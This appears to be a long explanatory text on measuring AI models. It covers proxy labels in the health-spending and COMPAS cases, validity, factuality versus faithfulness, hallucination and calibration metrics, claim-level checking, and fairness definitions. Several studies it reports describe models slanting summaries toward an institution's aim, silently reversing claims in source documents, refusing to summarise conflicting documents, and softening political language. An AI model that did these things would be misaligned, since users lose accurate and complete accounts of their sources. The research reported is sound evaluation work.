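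Jacobs and Wallach recommend two kinds of check. *Reliability* asks whether a measure gives the same result when the construct has not changed. The developers of Universal Credit could have moved the start of the window by a few days and seen whether the income changed. *Validity* asks whether the measure captures the right thing. It is a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects:

| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
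|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests include false arrests and leave out crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, validated measures of the construct? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
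| Discriminant | Does it pick up a different construct? | Health spending reflects access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Patients with the same predicted spending should be about equally ill |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct? | A measure of social status should find worse health among people of low status |
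| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Universal Credit claimants went without money they needed |

The check for convergent validity can mislead. A score for the risk of reoffending would probably agree with other scores that also rely on arrests, but all of them would have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach therefore accept agreement as evidence only if somebody has already validated the other measure.

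Testing a model on new data does not establish whether the data measure the intended concept. Comparing predicted arrests with actual arrests shows how well the model predicts arrests, but not whether arrests are a good measure of crime, and improving the model will not resolve that question. The same applies when a language model grades the outputs of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses this framework to examine that practice.

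### Health spending as a proxy for health need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually good evidence of the effects of a poor proxy because they obtained a commercial algorithm's inputs and predictions together with the patients' later health and costs. American health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year.

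The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared Black and white patients who had the same score:

| | Black patients | White patients |
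|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of risk | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Medical costs the following year, at the median risk | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs the following year, in the top 5% of risk | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score. Their costs, however, were about the same.

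The algorithm did not use race as an input. The difference came from its reference label, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. An evaluator who looked only at spending would have found little wrong, because the algorithm was well calibrated on that label for both groups. But Black patients' medical costs were on average $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

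Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad causes. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to a doctor because of transport, work or childcare. Race may also affect care directly, through doctors' perceptions of their patients and patients' trust in the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors took up significantly more preventive care.

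To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also tested the effect of changing the label by training three new models in the same way, to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model for total costs and 26.7% under the model for chronic conditions. The model for chronic conditions was worse at identifying patients with high spending. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the model for total costs.

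The 26.7% is probably the better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label, because the simulation that reached 46.5% used the conditions patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. Both figures rest on a count of chronic conditions, which is itself a proxy for health. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the true gap in health would be larger than the measured one. The blood tests and blood pressure readings partly protect against this because they don't depend only on a doctor's diagnosis.

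Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions 26.9%.

Predicting spending was a reasonable choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and costs are easy to find in insurance records. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The mistake was to treat predicted spending as a measure of need. No formula converts one into the other, and the relationship between them differed for Black and white patients.

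A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, suggests that developers could catch such a mistake early. It re-examined the same case using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. It reports that a measure called AEquity could identify from this sample which of the three labels would minimise the bias. Someone still has to think of a better label and collect it before any method can recommend it.

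### Targets that may have no true value

Spending and illness are both facts about a patient, though illness is harder to measure. An individual's probability of reoffending, by contrast, may not be a fact at all. COMPAS, a tool used in the American justice system, scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, which its documentation defines as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. Even if the police caught every offender and arrested nobody else, the records after two years would show only whether a defendant had reoffended, not whether the probability had been 20% or 40%.

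*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) argues that no true probability distribution generates the data, at least in predictions about people. Machine learning theory usually assumes that a fixed distribution does, and that the model tries to approximate it. According to the paper, people construct the probabilities by deciding whom to count as similar. Philosophers call the difficulty of making this choice the *reference class problem*.

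Here are invented figures for 1,000 defendants, showing how many were arrested again within two years:

| | Unemployed | Employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 140 of 250 | 60 of 250 | 200 of 500 |
| 25 or over | 60 of 250 | 40 of 250 | 100 of 500 |
| Total | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 |

The risk figure for a 22-year-old defendant with a job depends on which group the defendant is compared with. It is 40% based on age alone, 20% based on employment alone, 24% based on both and 30% based on neither. All four are correct frequencies. Adding the defendant's address, schooling and family would change the figure again, and with enough details the group would shrink to one person, for whom the frequency can only be 0% or 100%.

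Very small groups don't help either. Höltgen and Williamson imagine three loan applicants, among millions, who share a very high income and an otherwise favourable profile. Two of them happen to default. The default rate for that profile is then two in three, but it would be strange to refuse the next such applicant for that reason, since one more case would change the rate to one half or three quarters.

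Predictions from real models also depend on choices made in building them. Höltgen and Williamson trained models on census data from the four largest American states to predict income, using either one year of data or four. The choice hardly affected overall accuracy, yet around 10% of individual predictions changed by at least 10%. They also cite work on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which models with nearly the same average performance commonly gave the same person predictions 20 to 40 percentage points apart.

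Such disagreement does not prove that there is no true probability. Two thermometers can give different readings in a room that has a single temperature. The 22-year-old may still have a true risk, fixed by the complete state of the world, that all the models approximate badly. Höltgen and Williamson reply that nobody has access to that state or could calculate with it, so such a probability would be irrelevant to the predictions people make. This may not settle whether a true probability exists, but an evaluator cannot use a number that nobody could record as a reference label.

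An evaluator can still compare models by their average error over a stated population. In the invented data, with an arrest counted as 1 and no arrest as 0, a model that uses only age and a model that uses only employment both have a mean squared error of 0.20, and both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the first gives the 22-year-old a 40% risk of arrest and the second gives 20%. A model that uses both facts has an error of about 0.19, so it predicts better for these defendants as a whole. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it does not make the model's estimate of 24% the 22-year-old's real risk.

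The Austrian public employment service used a model to help allocate job training, and defended its predictions as following "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Höltgen and Williamson object that, if there are no real chances to approximate, a low average error cannot by itself justify the developers' choices. A court that uses a figure of 24% would need to know which defendants the developers counted, which facts about those defendants the developers used, and that the figure refers to arrests.

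## True of the world and faithful to a source

People who ask a model for a correct answer may want one that matches the facts or one that matches a document they have supplied. This ambiguity remains even when the fact is easy to look up, such as the year a bridge opened.

Suppose a newspaper article says that a bridge opened in 1932, when it really opened in 1923. An editor gives the article to a language model and asks for a summary. *Factuality* is the agreement of a statement with the world. *Faithfulness* is its agreement with a source that the model received, whether or not the source is true. The model might write any of these:

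| Summary | True? | Faithful to the article? |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | No | Yes |
| "The bridge opened in 1923." | Yes | No |
| "The bridge opened in 1941." | No | No |
| "The article gives the opening year as 1932. (The correct year is 1923.)" | Yes | Yes |

A historian studying what newspapers reported needs the summary that gives the year as 1932, while a tourist needs the correct year, 1923. The summary with the note in brackets serves both because it gives the article's year and corrects it separately. When an article is accurate, a faithful summary of it is also true, so a test that uses only accurate articles cannot show whether a model is faithful to its source or true of the world.

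Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Trained annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found that more than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support, which researchers call a *hallucination*. A hallucination can be true, as when a model correctly added "2016" to its summary of an article about a London mayoral election that did not give the year. But over 90% of the hallucinations that brought in outside material were wrong. The researchers found no consensus on whether a summary may add true information, but they were willing to accept it where it improved the summary. "Hallucination" has since also come to mean a false answer to a question that comes with no source document.

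### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The simplest tests of factuality ask short questions that have one answer. Two examples are SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, which comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model cannot search the web and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference label is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. If the model says it does not know the value, the grader marks the response as not attempted, which is an *abstention*.

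Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The test has three metrics:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here are two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 40 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 40 |
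| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 40 / 40 = 100% | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| Net score | 60 − 40 = 20 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

X scores better on accuracy, and Y scores better on the other two metrics. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so X's rate of 100% means that X gave a wrong answer every time it failed to give a right one, not that all its answers were wrong.

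Suppose Y had guessed on the 40 questions it left unanswered, with a one in four chance of being right each time. It would have gotten about 10 right and 30 wrong, for a total of 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as X. Its accuracy would have risen by ten points although it had learned nothing. Accuracy gives zero for both an abstention and a mistake, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and others, who attribute much of language models' tendency to make up answers to this kind of scoring.

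The net score adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each mistake. This equal weighting is a choice, like a clinic's choice of threshold. If each mistake subtracted k points, X would score 60 − 40k and Y would score 50 − 10k, so Y is ahead only when k is more than one third. A model maximises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k), which is 50% when k = 1. A law firm that considers a false citation five times as bad as a correct one is good would want its model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 83%.

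In the current results, too, the leading model depends on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Fable's two figures imply that it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, which puts its hallucination rate near 57%. Carbon answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. Fable is probably more useful to someone who can check the answers, but someone who has to act on them unchecked may prefer Carbon.

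A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a small model that presumably declines most of the questions. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Only three of those models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis later recorded a best score of 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise if anything understates the improvement.

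### Calibration and the Brier score

When a model abstains, an evaluator learns only that its confidence fell below some threshold. The evaluator learns more by asking for a probability with every answer and checking whether the model is calibrated. For example, a calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80%.

The usual metric for stated probabilities is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. An answer given a 90% probability has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

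This rule gives a model no reason to exaggerate. Suppose that a share p of some group of answers is right, and that the model states the probability q for each of them. Its Brier score on the group is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the model's output, so the score is lowest when q equals p. Overstating the probability raises the score as much as understating it by the same amount.

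Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose models V and W each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. V assigns a probability of 60% to every answer. W assigns 90% to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 30% to the other 50, 15 of which are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but V has a Brier score of 0.24 and W has one of 0.15. W is more useful because the user can tell from its probabilities which answers to check. If both models answered only when their probability was above 50%, V would answer all 100 questions and get a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 20, while W would answer 50 and get 40.

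### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so a single grade tells the evaluator little. The common solution is to split the text into single claims and check each one. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, did this for biographies. Take the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes." It contains a claim about her birthplace, one about her year of birth and one about her prizes. A language model checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia. Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so two of the three claims pass, and the *factual precision* of the sentence is 67%:

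factual precision = supported claims / all claims

Some sentences do not split neatly into checkable claims. "She was an inspiration to many" is hard to verify, and "She won it again in 1911" can't be understood without the sentence before it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a successor, VeriScore, that addresses both problems by extracting only verifiable claims and taking the surrounding sentences into account.

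Precision favors short answers, since an answer with only one claim scores 100% if that claim is true. Evaluators therefore also measure *recall*, which is how much of what belongs in the answer is there. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out a rough version that divides the number of supported claims by a target number K and counts anything above the target as 100%. If K is 20, an answer with five true claims has a recall of 25%, but an answer with twenty true and trivial claims has a recall of 100%. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) also object that earlier work based the target on the number of claims that models typically make, which is a poor guide to what a reader needs.

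Their own method retrieves documents about the question, extracts a list of facts from them and has a model rate how important each fact is. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, optionally weighted by importance. Suppose the list for Curie contains her Nobel Prizes (weight 1), her birthplace (0.5) and her cycling honeymoon (0.1). An answer that leaves out only the honeymoon has a plain recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 1.5 / 1.6, or 94%.

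Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33% and a recall of 7% on one of their three sets of questions, but on another set, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The models were also small or old. The precision figures are probably too low, because most of the claims that failed were missing from the retrieved documents, not contradicted by them, and may still be true.

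Checking an answer against a list of separate facts also works poorly for some questions. Two good answers about which dishes use a certain spice may name entirely different dishes, and in an answer about how a machine developed, the order of the steps matters. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, built a test called GAMUT to handle such cases. It has 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view. Each question comes with about 15 yes-or-no checks that human annotators have reviewed. One check might be whether the answer names at least two of seven suitable dishes, and another might be whether it gives the steps in the right order.

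The checks fall into three tiers of importance. Within a tier, a contradiction costs more than an omission:

tier score = (met + ½ × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

An answer that meets six checks, partly meets two, misses one and contradicts one scores (6 + 1 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 1 + 2), or 45%. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 7 / 10, or 70%.

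Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the 14 models in the study, 58.7%. Its answers contradicted only 4% of the checks but missed 29%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest, under 3%, but came third because it missed 39%. Part of the difficulty was recognising the object in the photograph. When the researchers named it in the question, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%. GAMUT measures completeness better than a flat list does, but it does not replace a test of precision, because a false statement about something outside the checks does not lower the score.

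### True sentences and a slanted text

The six true sentences about rent control would pass every check for precision despite their slant, which needs a measure of its own. Suppose a bank has six facts about an investment fund. Three of them favour it: it returned 9% last year, it charges no entry fee, and savers can start with 50 dollars. The other three count against it: it lost 14% the year before, it charges 2.1% a year, and leaving within five years costs 8% of the balance. The bank's chatbot writes:

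"The fund returned 9% last year. It charges no entry fee, and you can start with just 50 dollars."

All three claims are true, so the precision is 100%. Recall is 50%, which shows that half the facts are missing but not that all the missing ones are unfavourable. A summary with two facts from each side and a summary with three favourable facts and one unfavourable fact both have a recall of 67%. To measure the slant, an evaluator has to compare the two sides:

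selection = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

This gives 0 for the balanced summary, 0.67 for the one with three favourable facts and one unfavourable fact, and 1 for the chatbot's text.

The formula comes from Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three favourable and three unfavourable facts, and had 12 model configurations summarise the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that included an institution's aim, such as getting more people to invest. They then measured changes in which facts were selected, how much text each side received, which side came first, whether the numbers were kept, and how favourable the wording was.

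Even when given an institution's aim to serve, the models included about 99% of the facts on both sides. But 11 of the 12 moved favourable facts significantly nearer the front, and all 12 used more favourable wording. Calling a maximum cost "just $8,900", for example, keeps the number but makes it sound small. A small language model judged the wording, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the direction was the same for every model. The finding that models rarely omit facts may not apply to ordinary questions, because a summary has room for six short facts, while an answer about rent control has to leave out nearly everything.

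*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines discussions between several models, observes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when many survive.

Changing the order of events can reverse the meaning of a story. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Mike, who is violent towards Amy. She leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, although each event happened. The researchers made 1,303 sets of such reordered summaries and tested whether evaluation methods could tell them from accurate ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, scored 50.5. GPT-4o mini, the model FActScore used for checking, scored 64.2 when it judged each summary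 as a whole. A stronger model would probably be better at judging whole summaries, but it would not help a method that checks each claim separately, because the claims are all true. The researchers' method also checks the order of events, and it outperformed the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

### Testing an answer against a document

Tests of faithfulness use the same technique, but they check the output against the supplied document instead of the outside world. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints typical instructions for a grader model. The grader receives the document and one sentence of the summary, and passes the sentence only if the document directly supports, or trivially implies, every factual claim in it. Paraphrase is acceptable, but new information is not, and the grader must fail the sentence when in doubt. The addition "2016" would fail by this standard, even though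 it is true.

Practitioners call faithfulness to a source *grounding*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes results from a public leaderboard by the company Vectara, which measures how often models hallucinate when they summarise news articles. The rates for the top 15 models ran from 1.8%, for a model from Ant Group, to 5.4%. These rates cannot be compared with the much higher hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, because copying from a page is easier than recalling a fact, and the AA-Omniscience rate is calculated only over the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A grounding score is a form of precision, so a model that copied out the first sentence of every article would score perfectly.

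*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) notes that a test that checks only whether answers are true cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied document from one that ignored it and happened to give the right answer. Its own test, on geography questions, therefore labels each claim for both its source and its correctness.

### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

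The case of the wrong bridge date calls for documents that are false on purpose. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of them. Both documents in a pair have the same wording and present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but in one the claim agrees with what models have learned and in the other it conflicts. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The researchers then calculate:

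FaithGap = faithful share for agreeing documents − faithful share for conflicting documents

All 22 model versions tested summarised agreeing documents faithfully more often than conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarised 99% of the agreeing documents faithfully but 66.7% of the conflicting ones.

That figure combines failures of very different seriousness. On conflicting documents about safety and social bias, Claude refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time, which any user would notice. It silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases, while Tulu-3 70B, an open model, did so in 46.9%, misleading readers about what the document said. Before developers trained Tulu-3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its rate was 6.2%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models not to repeat harmful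 claims, even in tasks that require repeating them. A doctor's note-taking program, for instance, should record what the patient reported even if it is medically implausible.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found a much weaker effect. They gave nine open models short data entries about Czech and Slovak matters, some true and some with names or dates swapped, and asked the models to express them in sentences. False entries lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. With a different grader, whose scores matched those of human annotators less closely, the drop was 0.18, so a poor grader can create much of such an effect. Models still departed from false entries in individual cases. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the true year.

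The two results are probably compatible. Most of the Czech and Slovak facts were obscure, and the best model sorted only 54% of the entries correctly into true, false and fictional. The documents by Zahraei and colleagues included well-known falsehoods about health and social groups. On political and moral claims, where models had no firm answer, every model summarised at least 86.6% faithfully when asked directly. Silent correction seems most likely when a claim is both plainly false and potentially harmful.

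### Reporting what political parties stand for

A voter who asks where a party stands on rent control needs a faithful report of a position, whatever the merits of the position. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this using party statements from the official voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave three models a party, an issue and a passage of evidence. Three other models then graded each answer by majority vote on a rubric of yes-or-no questions under three headings:

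- *Faithfulness*: whether the answer gives the party's position accurately, without inventing claims or merging opposed ones.
- *Impartiality*: whether it avoids praise, criticism and loaded language, and neither softens the party's rhetoric nor presents its opinions as facts.
- *Epistemic calibration*: whether its certainty suits the evidence, and whether it admits what the evidence leaves open.

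The last heading concerns the wording of an answer, since the models stated no probabilities and nobody could compute a Brier score.

The researchers also altered the evidence to see what would happen when it was poor. These are the German results, averaged over the three models:

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| Position buried among irrelevant passages | within 1 point of 97% |
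| Position swapped for that of an opposing party | within 1 point of 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| Vague passage | 85% |
| Two conflicting passages | 80% |

The models did well with swapped positions, reporting what the passage said even though it contradicted the party's real view. This fits the suggestion that a false claim alone does not lead models to correct a source silently. They did worse when the evidence was inconclusive. Given two conflicting passages, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often adopted the first without mentioning the conflict.

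Across all conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.8%, GPT-5.4 91.3% and Qwen3.6 Flash 86.6%. Despite their similar scores, Claude and GPT-5.4 behaved differently when given no relevant passage. GPT-5.4 always abstained and scored 100%. Claude and Qwen usually reported that the evidence was missing but then sometimes answered from memory. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time, and Qwen's did 79% of the time. Most of these answers were therefore true but had no basis in the supplied text. The rubric marks them down, although the instructions did not tell the models to use only that text. The researchers chose this rule because parties change their positions after a model's training ends, and the voter cannot tell when an answer from memory is out of date.

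The models scored highest on impartiality, at 98%, but they tended to soften strong political language. This affected the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke more than the centre-left SPD. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's results improved most. The size of the effect is uncertain because the graders agreed less on softening than on any other question about impartiality, and no human checked their verdicts. The graders also compared each answer with a rewritten version of the party's statement that used more intense language than the original, so some of the apparent softening may have brought the answer closer to the party's original wording.

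The German parties' scores were all between 94% and 99% when the evidence was clear, but they differed more when it was poor. When Qwen had no relevant passage, its score for Die Linke was 28 points lower than for the other parties, mainly because it answered from memory more often. Qwen would therefore have been less reliable for voters interested in Die Linke than its 74% average in that condition would lead them to expect.

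## Bias as unequal error between groups

Many people who ask for a "bias-free" model want its outputs to be equally reliable for everyone, whatever their sex, race or district. They want to rule out gaps like Qwen's, but between groups of people instead of parties. However, errors can be counted in several ways, and a model that is equal across groups by one measure is often unequal by another.

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, give the example of an invented model that flags insurance claims as possible fraud:

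| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims that the model flagged | 7 of 14 | 2 of 7 |
| Honest claims that the model flagged | 6 of 28 | 6 of 14 |
| Flagged claims that were fraudulent | 7 of 13 | 2 of 8 |

The model classifies 62% of all 63 claims correctly, but its accuracy is 69% on men's claims and 48% on women's. A third of the claims in each group are fraudulent, yet the model flags 43% of women's honest claims and 21% of men's.

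### Three definitions of equal error

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In the formulas below, P means "share" and the vertical bar means "among":

P(flagged | honest, men) = P(flagged | honest, women)

P(flagged | fraudulent, men) = P(flagged | fraudulent, women)

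The second line equalises the share of frauds that the model finds, and therefore the share it misses. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people with the favourable outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group.

*Predictive parity* requires equal precision, meaning that a flag is right equally often in every group:

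P(fraudulent | flagged, men) = P(fraudulent | flagged, women)

*Calibration within groups* requires a model's probabilities, or scores, to be calibrated for each group separately. For every score s:

P(fraudulent | score s, men) = P(fraudulent | score s, women) = s

A calibrated model can still fail predictive parity. Suppose it flags every claim with a score above 50%, and most flagged claims from men score near 90% while most from women score near 60%. The scores are accurate for both groups, but the flags are correct far more often for men.

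Some people favor *demographic parity*, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues object that this ignores errors. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another. Where base rates differ, it would also rule out a model that made no mistakes.

### Why the definitions conflict

The three definitions conflict when base rates differ between groups. In the insurance example, men and women commit fraud at the same rate, so a better model could satisfy all three.

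Suppose two regions, north and south, each produce 1,000 claims. Half of the northern claims and a fifth of the southern claims are fraudulent. In both regions, a model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims, and 80% of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Frauds flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
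| False negative rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

An honest claimant in the north is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in the south. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such gaps follow from an identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision. A precision of 80% means one wrong flag for every four right ones, so (1 − PPV) / PPV is 0.25. Multiplying by the share of frauds found, 0.8, gives 0.2 wrong flags per fraudulent claim. The number of fraudulent claims per honest claim, p / (1 − p), is 1 in the north and 0.25 in the south, so the false positive rates have to be 20% and 5%.

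The insurer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If it lets the southern rate rise to 20% and still finds the same frauds, it flags 160 honest claims there and precision falls to 50%. If it lowers the northern rate to 5% and keeps precision at 80%, it can flag only 100 of the 500 northern frauds. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) lists equal base rates and a model that never produces a false positive as the two exceptions to this conflict.

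Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They set three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
3. People who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to:

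y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

If two groups have different values of p, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when x = 1 and y = 0. Everyone with the outcome then gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets 0%.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both results came out of an argument about COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants on their risk of a new arrest. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, for the news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending at similar rates for white defendants (59%) and black defendants (63%), but its errors differed:

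| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the conclusion that the tool was racially biased. It argued for predictive parity, which COMPAS satisfied. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis argued for calibration, which COMPAS also roughly satisfied. ProPublica replied that things look very different to the defendants, particularly those the tool wrongly classified as future criminals.

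Chouldechova re-examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting those base rates and ProPublica's error rates into her identity gives a precision of about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The two sides were therefore describing the same results. The errors were also unequal at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set its cut-off for "higher risk" too low.

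Precision matters most to a judge, who sees the label and wants to know how likely a new arrest is. A defendant who will not be arrested again cares most about the false positive rate, which is the chance of getting a high-risk label anyway. Chouldechova calculated that if a high-risk label added ten months to a sentence, black defendants with no later arrest would serve about two months longer on average than white defendants with no later arrest. If the label instead led to support, such as drug treatment, a false positive would do less harm and a missed case might do more.

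### What the theorem does not show

The theorem does not show that COMPAS was fair, or that complaints about unequal errors are confused. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one condition over another. The theorem applies equally to scores that a judge assigns by intuition, so it is not an argument for leaving risk assessment to people.

It also leaves some gaps avoidable. If the two regions had base rates of 50% and 48%, the false positive rates would be 20% and 18.5%, a difference few people would notice. If COMPAS's precision had been 61% and its false negative rate 38% for both races (the midpoints of the actual figures), its false positive rates would have been about 41% and 25%. Unequal base rates can therefore account for about 16 points of the measured gap, which was over 21 points.

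Developers can choose to equalise error rates between groups. Hardt and colleagues describe how to do this by setting a different threshold for each group and, if necessary, making some decisions at random. The drawback is that two people with the same score may be treated differently because of their group. Equal rates overall may also hide unequal rates within smaller groups. Chouldechova warns in an earlier version of her paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), that error rates can match for two races and still differ among defendants with similar criminal records.

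### Labels that are wrong for one group

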